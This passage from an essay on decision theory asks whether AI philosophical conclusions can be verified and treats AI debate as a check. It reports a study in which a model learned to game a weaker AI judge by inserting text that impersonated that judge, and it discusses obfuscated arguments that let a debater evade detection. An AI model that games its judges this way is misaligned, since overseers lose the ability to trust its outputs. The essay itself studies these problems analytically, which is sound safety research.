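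Exploiting a CDT agent doesn't require LDT. A rock with "$9" painted on it would get $9 from a CDT proposer, because the proposer would see that no smaller offer works. The rock would even get $9 from an LDT agent that simply made the best response to it. To avoid rewarding such demands, an agent that considers $5 fair can accept an offer of $1 with a probability slightly below 5/9. Someone who tries to keep $9 then expects slightly less than the $5 they would get by making a fair offer. The agent loses the $1 whenever it refuses.

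If two LDT agents meet, each might try to commit first, and *Ultimatum game* says that nobody has derived a formal solution. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argued that if a policy is best in advance, a CDT agent could commit to it too. He added in the discussion that using LDT doesn't guarantee that the other side will choose the same fair policy. This second point seems right about bargaining in general, and it weakens Yudkowsky's contrast, since an LDT agent can also lose to a stubborn opponent. But the first point doesn't help a CDT agent facing a rival whose demand it regards as already fixed.

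### Which agents would inherit the weakness?

Cohen also doubted that an LDT agent could tell which agents were a CDT agent's sons. The term can't cover every agent created after a CDT agent existed, because some human has presumably been a CDT agent, and then everyone would get the bad deal. An AI can also produce aligned agents in many ways, such as by persuading someone else to build one. He asked whether an LDT agent whose human creator had a CDT ancestor would get only one cent.

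Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents should tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT. Cohen was not convinced, because he thought Son-of-CDT could be almost anything, depending on what adversaries the CDT agent expected. If a rival would treat at least one possible successor fairly, the CDT agent would build that successor. A rival that would treat none of them fairly would have to mistreat every agent created after the first CDT agent.

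This is a good objection to a rival that discriminates by ancestry. A more careful rival could ask only whether the builder chose this successor because it expected the rival to be stubborn. A human ancestor who happened to like CDT made no such choice, so the rival would gain nothing by punishing the ancestor's remote descendants. But this rival would need to know a lot about how the successor came to exist.

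Linda Linsefors asked in the same Facebook discussion how the LDT agent would learn the successor's history. A Son-of-CDT might avoid exploitation if it could pass for an agent that had always been LDT-like, or just leave its rival unsure.

In a simple case, the successor doesn't need a perfect disguise, because the rival's uncertainty is enough. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability r that the proposer descends from a CDT agent and would pay $9.99, and that any other proposer would offer $5 and no more. Insisting on $9.99 is worth $9.99 × r on average, while accepting $5 is worth $5 for certain, so the rival should insist only if r is above about 50%. However, a superintelligent rival might have many ways to investigate, and disguise doesn't help against a rival that already has the original code.

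Cohen's other reply was that the first unbounded AI would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anything able to challenge it from ever being built. He admitted that relying on this would concede much of the argument about decision theory. He added that even a limited first AI has to prevent dangerous rivals to secure an existential win. Once builders know how to make it do this, he argued, a better decision theory adds nothing.

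If an AI can prevent every rival on Earth from arising, it never has to play the ultimatum game with one. But it could still have to deal with distant superintelligences, which Tyre mentioned as possible partners for cooperation, or with anyone who exploits it before it has secured its position. Yudkowsky himself allowed CDT for a limited first AI that could not freely modify itself, but thought it unsuitable for ambitious projects such as CEV.

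### Do decision theories converge?

Yudkowsky replied to Tyre that decision theory has several stable endpoints, so an AI that improves itself won't necessarily develop every part of it that its builders want, and the same is true of goals. Another participant in the thread said that decision theory is probably more like values than empirical beliefs, since nothing guarantees that sufficiently intelligent agents will agree on it. A CDT agent and an EDT agent that both rewrite themselves end up with different theories.

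A third participant found this extremely unlikely, and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. The reply was that a self-modifying CDT agent will cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, but its successor will still differ from an EDT agent's successor. Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict and cooperation between AIs, added that the CDT agent will commit to cooperating only with copies whose actions that commitment causally affects.

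Suppose an agent's copy left Earth before noon and is now too far away for the two to exchange signals. Both rewrite themselves in the same way and then play the prisoner's dilemma for the payoffs used earlier. If they are CDT agents, each regards the other's choice of successor as fixed, so both install successors that defect in this game and get $1 each. If they are EDT agents, each treats its own choice of successor as evidence of what the other installs, so both install successors that cooperate and get $3 each. Both kinds of successor cooperate with a copy made on Earth after noon.

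The advocate of convergence accepted that there would be some differences, but thought that was very different from decision theory being like values. They compared decision theories to Bayesian priors, the probabilities that an agent starts with. Suppose one person expects a coin to land heads 50% of the time, as if they had seen two tosses, and another expects 90%, as if they had seen a hundred. After 10,000 real tosses with 7,000 heads, their estimates are about 70.0% and 70.2%. But, as Bostrom noted about epistemology, an agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it, so priors converge only within classes. The advocate guessed that decision theories do too, and that all actual minds might turn out to belong to one class, but was not confident and said that nobody had really studied it.

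The comparison is useful, but decision theory has no equivalent of the coin tosses. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent watch a thousand people play Newcomb's problem. Both expect the one-boxers to leave with a million dollars, and both are right. They disagree about whether the one-boxers chose well, and nothing they see will change that. An agent can learn from observation how accurate a predictor is, but not whether to treat the correlation between its choice and an earlier prediction as a reason to act. Human specialists have known one another's arguments for decades and still disagree.

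The participant also questioned whether values are a good example of something that doesn't converge. Most minds represent their values only partially, and they need a lot of reasoning to turn that into a definite ordering of outcomes. This reasoning relies on their beliefs and decision theory, so if those converge, values may converge somewhat too.

Decision theories would probably converge in everyday dealings between AIs, because a self-modifying CDT agent will learn to cooperate with any partner that responds to what it has become. Agents could still disagree permanently in unusual cases involving early predictions and distant copies, however much each improved itself. There is a separate dispute about how much those cases matter. The participant who compared decision theory to values suggested that builders could treat the two alike, by making AIs avoid actions that depend on a decision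 theory people might not endorse on reflection.

Training could also push an AI towards a decision theory without any reflection. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an early demonstration. The experimenters trained the language model Kimi in prisoner's dilemmas between copies of itself, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Kimi became more sympathetic to CDT, even in abstract discussion. In an earlier run, the trained model favoured CDT and discounted the popularity of the opposite view on LessWrong on the grounds that the site's users were amateurs.

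A simple model suggests how this can happen. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability x, independently of the other. A copy that happens to cooperate earns $3 × x on average. One that defects earns $5 × x + $1 × (1 − x), which is $(1 + x) more. Training therefore favours defection at every value of x, so x falls until both copies always defect. Their average earnings fall along with x, to $1 each.

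However, one reader of the Kimi post, who generally prefers functional decision theory, thought that even that theory should probably recommend defection in this setting. They suggested that the model may have moved towards CDT because people associate CDT with defecting. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which theory a reflective AI would reach, but it suggests that the theory an AI starts with may be a side effect of how developers score its games.

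### Changing a theory by its own rules, or by philosophy

The agent at noon asked only which rule would have the best causal effects if it installed that rule then. Dai contrasted this reasoning from its current decision theory with doing philosophy. A philosopher who gives up CDT after hearing about the distant copy doesn't first calculate whether changing their mind will have good causal effects.

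The two-predictor example shows that an AI's starting decision theory can still matter when the AI uses it to choose a new one. The example doesn't rule out an AI reaching a better theory through philosophical reasoning. Tyre's original question was arguably about such reasoning, because he imagined the AI noticing problems just as the Singularity Institute's researchers had, and they didn't use CDT to decide whether to criticise CDT. Yudkowsky's reply to Cohen is about what an agent would build if it used CDT to choose its new decision theory.

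But an AI could do excellent philosophy and still not change its decision theory. Suppose that at noon the part of an AI that studies decision theory correctly concludes that LDT is right. Another part, which still uses CDT, decides which code to install. It reads the conclusion, calculates that the LDT rule would earn $1,000 less than Son-of-CDT, and installs Son-of-CDT. The AI can explain why CDT is wrong but still uses CDT to decide how to respond, which is a very literal case of Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition.

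To benefit from the AI's philosophical work, builders would have to let its conclusions replace its decision rule even if the old rule ranks the change as worse. The old rule would then no longer be a safeguard, so the AI would adopt a bad theory if a bad argument for it were persuasive enough.

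## Can a philosophical answer be checked by someone who could not have found it?

An AI that changes its decision theory whenever it meets a good enough argument needs a way to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones, and so do the people who depend on it. Yudkowsky wants builders to know why their program will output the right answer. His objection would be much weaker if people could reliably check a philosophical answer that they could not have found, because they could then run a program they don't understand, discard its wrong answers and keep a right one.

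The checker would have to reject nearly all wrong answers. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 accounts of free will and one of them is right. A checker who always accepts the right account, but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, will accept about ten wrong accounts along with the right one.

### Debates without a last round

Mathematicians can often check an answer they could not have found, as when they confirm a factorisation by multiplying. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares mathematics to NP, though he allows for a couple more rounds in which people find and fix flaws in a proof. He suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical problem, which would put philosophy at the opposite extreme. Someone who has heard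 the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a reply, and a reply to the reply still doesn't know whether the next argument would change their mind.

Schmidhuber's general Turing machine, which can edit what it has printed, makes the difficulty more exact. Suppose someone wants to know whether a computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no ordinary program can answer this correctly in every case. A machine that can edit its answer can do it, in a sense. It prints "never stops", runs the program, and changes the answer to "stops" if the program stops. It makes at most one edit and always ends up with the right answer. But someone who reads "never stops" after a year can't tell whether that answer is final or the program will stop later. No formula gives a waiting time that is long enough for every program.

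Decision theory has been revised a few times. Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, philosophers worked out causal decision theory over about the next dozen years, and the logical decision theory (LDT) family appeared about thirty years later. Nobody can tell from the current state of the subject whether it will be revised again. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would reach the later revisions sooner, but it would have the same trouble knowing when it had finished. Comparing philosophy to a machine that keeps revising its answer may be too generous to philosophy, because the machine is certain to end up right and nobody has shown that philosophers are.

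### Why aren't you rich?

Decision theory seems easier to check than most of philosophy, because people can count the money. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people get nothing | 990 people get $1,000 |
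| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers point to the bottom row and ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Causal theorists compare people who faced the same boxes. In each of the other two rows, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more. David Lewis, who defended CDT, replied in 1981 that the predictor reserves the riches for irrational people.

This reply is partly right. Suppose a different predictor gives a million dollars to anyone it expects to reason by CDT. CDT agents would get rich, but nobody would count that in the theory's favour. So a fair test by wealth has to exclude problems that reward a way of reasoning for its own sake. Supporters of LDT can say that a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do, not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. A causal theorist can object that a fair problem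 pays agents only for their acts, while Newcomb's problem also pays them according to yesterday's prediction of what they would do.

Both sides accept every number in the table, but they disagree about which comparison is the right test of a decision theory. An AI might report that LDT agents earn the most in every fair problem. Even if its calculations were perfect, the report would convince only people who already agreed with the AI about which problems are fair.

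The test also divides the critics of CDT. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the large one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An EDT agent that saw the million would take both boxes, because it would already know what was in them and its choice would give it no further evidence about them. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so the EDT agent gets $1,000. An updateless agent would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million, so it gets the million. Supporters of EDT who have used wealth as an argument against CDT must either abandon their own theory or explain why wealth is not a good test in this case.

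### What a theorem can settle

Some parts of philosophy have proofs. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions will choose as if it were maximising the expected value of something. One of the conditions is that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A computer can check the proof, as can anyone with some mathematical training.

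However, CDT and EDT agents can both meet the conditions, because they disagree about which gamble each act amounts to. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent considers the million much less likely if it takes both boxes, while a CDT agent considers it equally likely either way. The theorem applies only after someone has settled which gamble each act is.

Theorems are better at showing that views conflict than at showing which one to give up. John Harsanyi proved one about ethics in 1955. Roughly, suppose each person's preferences and society's preferences all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and society is indifferent whenever every person is. Then the value of an outcome for society is a weighted sum of its values for individuals. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. To illustrate his objection, imagine that two patients equally need the only available kidney.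 With equal weights, the sum is the same whether a doctor simply gives the kidney to one of them or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. They can keep this view if they reject one of the conditions on society's preferences, but the theorem doesn't show whether they should.

A proof can show that premises contradict each other, but it can't show that consistent premises are false. Such proofs are still useful, and AI systems are now good enough at mathematics to look for them. People would then have to judge whether the premises express what they meant and whether the result matters, since a proof can be valid just because someone built the conclusion into a definition.

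### Counterexamples

Refutations can be much easier to check than to find. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two cases of justified true belief that don't seem to be knowledge. Readers could see in a few minutes what generations of philosophers had mostly overlooked. But more than sixty years later, philosophers still don't agree on what knowledge is. An AI that was good at finding counterexamples might help people discard false theories quickly without helping them much to recognise a true one.

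A test case works only if people are more confident about the case than about the theory. Nearly everyone is confident that looking at a stopped clock doesn't give you knowledge of the time. Newcomb's problem is supposed to be a counterexample to causal decision theory, but causal theorists think taking both boxes is the right answer. In counterfactual mugging, some people think paying $100 after the coin has landed tails is clearly foolish, and others think refusing is.

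One test that avoids these disagreements is whether a theory recommends keeping itself. CDT fails, since a CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor like Late will rewrite itself. A defender of CDT can reply that it is sometimes rational to take a pill that makes you irrational, for example if a villain rewards people for taking it. The test also can't choose between theories that pass it. Son-of-CDT and LDT would both keep themselves in the case of the two predictors, although LDT agents collect far more.

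### Agreement

If several people work on a problem separately and reach the same answer, that is usually a good sign. Suppose three reasoners are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no more often than one reasoner alone. If their mistakes are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than one reasoner, at 35.2%. Nobody knows whether philosophers are right more than half the time about questions like Newcomb's problem, so it is unclear whether a vote among them would help.

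Requiring AI judges to agree can make them less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of language models on claims about little-known technologies, each with a known answer. They instructed some judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels of three copies of the same model, discussion that had to end in consensus lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. About 54% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with about 5% of majority judges. In a version without forced consensus, minority judges who were right gave way much more often than those who were wrong.

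Panels of seven judges drawn from several different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports the idea that agreement is stronger evidence when the reasoners differ. But the experimenters had planted the false beliefs, so some of the judges were partly following instructions, and real philosophical mistakes may spread differently. The result also doesn't rule out Dai's earlier worry that all the reasoners might fail on a class of problems nobody has thought to test.

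### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious check in 2018. Two AIs of equal ability argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides who won. Developers reward the winner during training, hoping that lies will be easier to expose than to defend, so that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to something small. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large code change. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes only the step that calls a library of ready-made code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed,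 which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code.

In theory, this narrowing can leave the judge very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that a judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to settle a question that a circuit of s simple logical steps can answer. With about a million steps, that is 23 bits. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, names a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20-bit name, then checks the step by reading three more bits, which are Alice's result and the step's two inputs.

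A philosophical debate could also reach a single disputed step, but the judge might not be able to check it. AIs debating Newcomb's problem would quickly agree about the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the order of events, leaving a question such as whether an agent comparing its options should treat the contents of the boxes as fixed. A judge can read this question in seconds, but can't answer it by checking a library version or a table of logical operations. Philosophers had already narrowed the dispute about this far by the early 1980s.

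The theory also fixes the number of rounds in advance, which Dai suspects can't be done for philosophy. If a formula could give the length of debate needed to settle whether a given program ever stops, an ordinary program could work out the winner by going through every possible debate of that length. But Turing proved that no program can answer this question for every case. So some questions have definite answers that no debate of this kind can reliably settle, and some philosophical questions might be among them.

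### A flaw that nobody can locate

The 23-bit result assumes that Bob can find Alice's mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show beyond reasonable doubt that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but no known method would let either debater find it in a reasonable time. If Bob has to choose one claim to attack, he will usually choose a true one. Alice can then divide that range into ten and make the same claim about each part.

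Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in earlier experiments as well as in theory. A long philosophical argument can similarly reach an absurd conclusion by steps that each look fine, and readers can be sure that it has gone wrong without being able to say where. They are worse off than Bob in one way, because they have no quick test to confirm that the conclusion is false, and it might be surprising but true.

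In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the problem by asking Bob to say how probable each claim is instead of finding the false one. Alice then has to pick a claim whose probability he has got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified version with one round, Alice might pick a claim and say that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. She can't tell which claim is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and obfuscation no longer helps her.

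This also makes debate harder for honest debaters, because Bob can give low probabilities to the parts of a good argument too. Alice can be sure of winning with a good argument only if it is stable, which means that small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, for some fairly small number ρ. The paper's example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. For an argument with ten premises that all have to be true, ρ is 10, so if each premise has a 5% chance of being false, the conclusion can have a 50% chance of failing.

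If the only honest arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. This failure is safe, but it could be common in philosophy. The claim that knowledge is justified true belief is meant to cover every possible case, so a single counterexample from Gettier was enough to overturn it. People who want a theory that general may have to accept it without the protection this form of debate offers.

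### What the experiments measured

Debate has helped human judges with factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge disputed claims about it. After a debate between two AIs, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views also abandoned a correct answer less often after debates (8.6%) than after sessions with the adviser (22.9%).

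Carro and colleagues found something similar with 507 human participants. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The gain is large partly because the debate group started well below chance, and 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. AI judges without planted beliefs gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not statistically significantly.

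*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of this variation. In its experiments, one AI proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, another criticised them, and a weaker AI judged whether they were correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five combinations of models, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so one good criticism was nearly always enough. This result fits Dai's description of mathematics better than his description of philosophy.

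Debate can also make an AI less likely to learn to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model at Google DeepMind learned to solve mathematics problems by trying to convince a weaker AI judge. Without a critic to argue against it, the model learned tricks such as inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell as its reward rose. With a critic, its accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training against the correct answers gave 77.3%. But the researchers had to limit the length of the critic's arguments, because in early trials it had won nearly every debate by swaying the judge with very long ones.

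All these experimenters knew the right answers, so they could tell that debate had led judges towards the truth and not just towards the better talker. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the truth. This would be hard to test in philosophy, because researchers could measure how often a debate changed people's minds about Newcomb's problem but not how often it corrected them. Elasky's conditions would also be hard to meet, since a judge who can't check a critic's claims can only decide whether to believe them.

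### When the experts' definition is wrong

Dai once gave Yudkowsky a discouraging example from cryptography, where researchers write down a mathematical definition of security and prove that a system meets it. According to Dai, cryptographers often used definitions that turned out years later to be wrong, even though hundreds of researchers had been constantly trying to attack one another's ideas. He did not see how defining Friendliness could be easier and less prone to error.

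A definition might say that someone who sees only the scrambled message can learn nothing about what it says. A system could provably meet this definition and still be easy to break, because an attacker might also send altered messages to the recipient's computer and learn a little from each one it rejects. Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack of this sort on a widely used web encryption standard in 1998. Checking the proof would not have revealed the weakness, because the definition people had chosen did not account for altered messages.

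The theory of debate has had a similar problem. An earlier version of the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and corrected it. It is encouraging that experts caught the error, but they were checking a precise theorem rather than a theory of what people ought to value.

Yudkowsky replied to Dai that the resolutions of simple confusions usually look obvious in retrospect. He agreed that one person shouldn't try to define Friendliness alone, and thought a team would probably want a first-rate cryptographer. He also named two problems where it would be unusually hard to tell whether a solution was correct: certifying that a computer simulation is not a person, and distinguishing moral progress from moral error.

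His reply seems right about some confusions. Once people see that a question rests on a mistake, they often can't recover the feeling that it was difficult. But false answers can feel obvious too. Many two-boxers find it obvious that taking both boxes gets them an extra $1,000, and many one-boxers find it obvious that they should take the option that makes people rich. Dai had already told Yudkowsky that he wouldn't trust the end of someone's confusion as a sign that they had solved the problem.

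If Yudkowsky is right, his reply also weakens his own case against delegation, because an AI could find the resolutions and people would recognise them as obvious after reading them. He could answer that a person who works honestly on a problem until it stops being confusing has better evidence than someone who reads an AI's answer. The AI might have chosen that answer from billions of candidates because it was the most likely to stop readers feeling confused.

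## Could people solve the problems first, or put them off?

If working through a problem gives people better evidence than reading an AI's answer, they should do the philosophy themselves before building a seed AI. The Singularity Institute tried to do this for decision theory and continued after it became MIRI. Its success or failure matters because a poor human record would be a reason either to delegate the work to an AI or to avoid building anything that needs the answers.

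### Why MIRI studied decision theory

According to Dai, the institute worried that an AI with a flawed decision theory might give in to distant threats, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs. One person in a later discussion had heard that the institute also chose decision theory partly because it had people available to work on it.

Neither reason explains why the AI couldn't fix its decision theory later. Yudkowsky gave part of an answer in a 2013 strategy conversation (transcript in MIRI 2014). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that an AI with a poorly understood vision system could probably learn that system's limits and build others like it. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about vision, as long as the learning algorithm was well understood and made no policy decisions. He was much stricter about whatever controls an AI's actions and its changes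 to itself, because an error there could "twist the future purpose of the system".

The distinction makes sense because an AI with bad eyesight will bump into things and can learn from that, while an AI with a faulty rule for approving changes to itself will use that rule to judge any repair. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) does this when it turns itself into Son-of-CDT.

### Work that earlier AIs should not do

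In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research agenda. They expected AIs to do much of the work on the way to superintelligence, and accepted that early systems could help design later ones if people could trust the systems' research. They therefore looked for problems that people could not safely leave to machines, that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and whose solutions would help with safety in particular.

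Computer vision fails this last test, because a capable automated engineer could improve vision software even if its own vision were poor, and almost any goal would give it a reason to do so. The problem of making an AI tolerate its programmers' corrections passes easily, because an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers shouldn't be trusted to design a way to remove that reason.

The agenda also warns against delegating a task before people understand it. Someone who knows probability theory can ask an AI for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning, but someone who doesn't can ask only for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" and may get an answer to some other question. This is a weaker demand than Yudkowsky's in 2012, because people need only understand the question, not be able to answer it.

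Decision theory was one of the four topics in the agenda's main section because its central question was still unclear. An agent should presumably take the action that would lead to the best result. But a deterministic program will take only one action, so somebody has to define what "would" happen if it took another. Soares and Fallenstein thought that existing causal methods were probably good enough for building a superhuman AI, but that it might systematically act in undesirable ways even if its goals were good.

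Rob Bensinger of MIRI later said that the institute was not trying to install a particular theory and was content for an AI to reason well by accident, as long as it ended up safe and reliable. CDT and EDT both give strange advice in some cases, and MIRI took this as a sign that people had misunderstood something basic about decisions. Builders who didn't understand probability might still, by trial and error, produce a machine that reasons with probabilities, but they would have trouble predicting which designs would work or finding the cause of a fault. Soares made a similar comparison with rockets, where knowing the law of gravity doesn't provide an engine design but makes the engineering much easier.

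Bensinger added that fear that somebody would build CDT into an AI had never been the main reason for the work. His account fits the agenda better than it fits the 2012 list, in which Muehlhauser asked for a debugged version of timeless decision theory. It also makes success harder to recognise, since people can become less confused without agreeing on a theory.

One machine learning researcher doubted that MIRI's research would apply to the first powerful AIs, and pointed out that updateless decision theory does little to explain AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Another participant replied that probability theory and game theory did a lot to help people build such programs. It is harder to say whether MIRI's research could become equally useful soon enough.

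### When each step reveals more problems

In 2012, Dai complained that each step forward mostly showed how many problems were left. His example was Solomonoff induction, which is an advance in the theory of prediction but assumes that the predictor sits outside the world it predicts. An AI is part of its world, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein list identifying those worlds as an open problem.

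Giving the AI a goal raises another problem. Suppose its builders want it to make diamonds, which they define as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. Its best model of the world may be a long computer program in which nothing is labeled "carbon". If the program describes quantum physics, it may contain nothing that exactly matches the builders' idea of an atom. People could state this problem only after they had made the idea of prediction precise.

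Yudkowsky replied that a compact set of truths might lie behind the many confusions. There are precedents. Before Newton, the tides, the paths of comets and the elliptical orbits of the planets looked like separate puzzles. His laws of motion and gravitation explained them all, so anyone who had estimated the remaining work in 1680 by counting the puzzles would have badly overestimated it.

This is a good reply to the counting argument, but Dai had also said that nobody could reliably confirm progress in philosophy. Astronomers could test Newton's theory by predicting when a comet would return. A compact theory of decisions could be as elegant as Newton's theory and still be wrong.

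### A record of answers that did not last

Dai made a stronger version of the argument in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). The researcher Carl Shulman had written that a small Friendly AI team should adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai asked how the team could ever meet those standards, since philosophers have often made progress but have fully solved almost no significant problem. Yet a Friendly AI's design contains many philosophical assumptions, and a superintelligence might make some of them permanent.

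Suppose a design depends on ten philosophical answers, and the team has an independent 90% chance of being right about each. The chance that all ten are right is about 35%. To be 99% sure of all ten, the team would need to be about 99.9% sure of each.

Dai mainly feared that the team would solve the problems incorrectly and think it had solved them correctly; he was less worried that it would fail and waste its donors' money. He thought such a mistake had already happened, since Yudkowsky used to say that he had solved metaethics, and Dai had found the solution thoroughly unsatisfactory.

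One commenter objected that people stop calling a question philosophy once they solve it, so philosophy's record contains only failures. Dai answered that the questions that left philosophy were generally ones whose solutions people could check by proof or experiment, and that Friendly AI's problems did not seem to be of that kind. The commenter replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. That is a reason for hope, but it does not give a team the confidence it would need before starting a superintelligence.

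Yudkowsky's main reply was that the real answers should fit on a page or less once the confusion is gone. Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find. For example, computer scientists have long asked whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and nobody knows the answer, even though it is just yes or no. Dai also doubted that a justification would fit on the page, because people come to trust a philosophical idea by trying for a long time to find holes in it and failing.

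Yudkowsky also denied that the philosophers' record applied to him. He said they approached problems in ways he would never consider, so he could infer little from their failure to agree about free will. He treated only Gary Drescher as comparable, crediting him with solving free will the same way he had. Yudkowsky said he would be nervous if Drescher had spent decades failing at something Yudkowsky himself planned to try with the same methods.

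Dai asked about the people who first proposed utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, all of whom missed problems that others found later. He also reported that Drescher was not very confident that a decision is a logical fact about a program, which is the idea behind timeless and updateless decision theory. Drescher, the only member of Yudkowsky's comparison group, therefore had doubts about Yudkowsky's approach. Yudkowsky may well have had better methods than most philosophers, but new methods have little track record, which is a reason to be less certain about them.

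### What the research achieved

The theories in the LDT family give a single explanation for taking one box, cooperating with copies and refusing to pay in Retro Blackmail, answers that had seemed unrelated. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's hope for compact solutions. An agent following updateless decision theory also pays in counterfactual mugging, while one following timeless decision theory does not. Functional decision theory is less of a separate advance. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger describes it as roughly a name for approaches like updateless decision theory.

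Soares and Fallenstein also describe exact results by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. One simple program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If its logic is sound, a defector can never exploit it.

Two such programs cooperate, even though it might seem that each would wait for the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the proved statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement itself, so a proof that both cooperate exists. The programs don't have to be copies or even use the same programming language.

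The main open problem for logical decision theory is still how to specify what else would change if an agent's decision procedure gave a different output. An identical copy's choice would change too, but it is less clear what would happen to a program that makes the same choice 98% of the time. Functional decision theory needs a notion of logical causation to answer this, and a participant in a later discussion of MIRI's work reported that nobody had found one.

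Updateless agents also face a problem when they are unsure about mathematics. Such an agent chooses the policy that looked best by its earliest beliefs. That works if those beliefs already cover everything it might learn, so that learning only rules possibilities out. But in logical induction, MIRI's best theory of mathematical uncertainty, a reasoner starts out very ignorant and develops new concepts as it thinks. An agent that always deferred to its earliest beliefs would therefore choose its policy without using the concepts it developed later.

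Agents that can reason about each other may also settle on outcomes that are very bad for all of them. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates 1% of the time if the other follows this same rule, and otherwise always defects. With the payoffs used earlier, each expects about $1.03. A player who switches to always defecting gets $1, so neither wants to switch, even though both would get $3 by cooperating. Nobody in that discussion had a way to rule out such outcomes without leaving agents open to exploitation.

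Dai once thought decision theory was easier to make progress on than most philosophy, because a theory has to handle so many puzzles at once that people can tell when one theory is clearly better than another. He conceded in the comments on *On the purposes of decision theory research* that the lack of clear recent progress could count against this view. He wasn't optimistic that people would solve decision theory definitively, so he thought any superintelligence would still need to find and fix flaws in its own.

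### How philosophers answered Newcomb's problem

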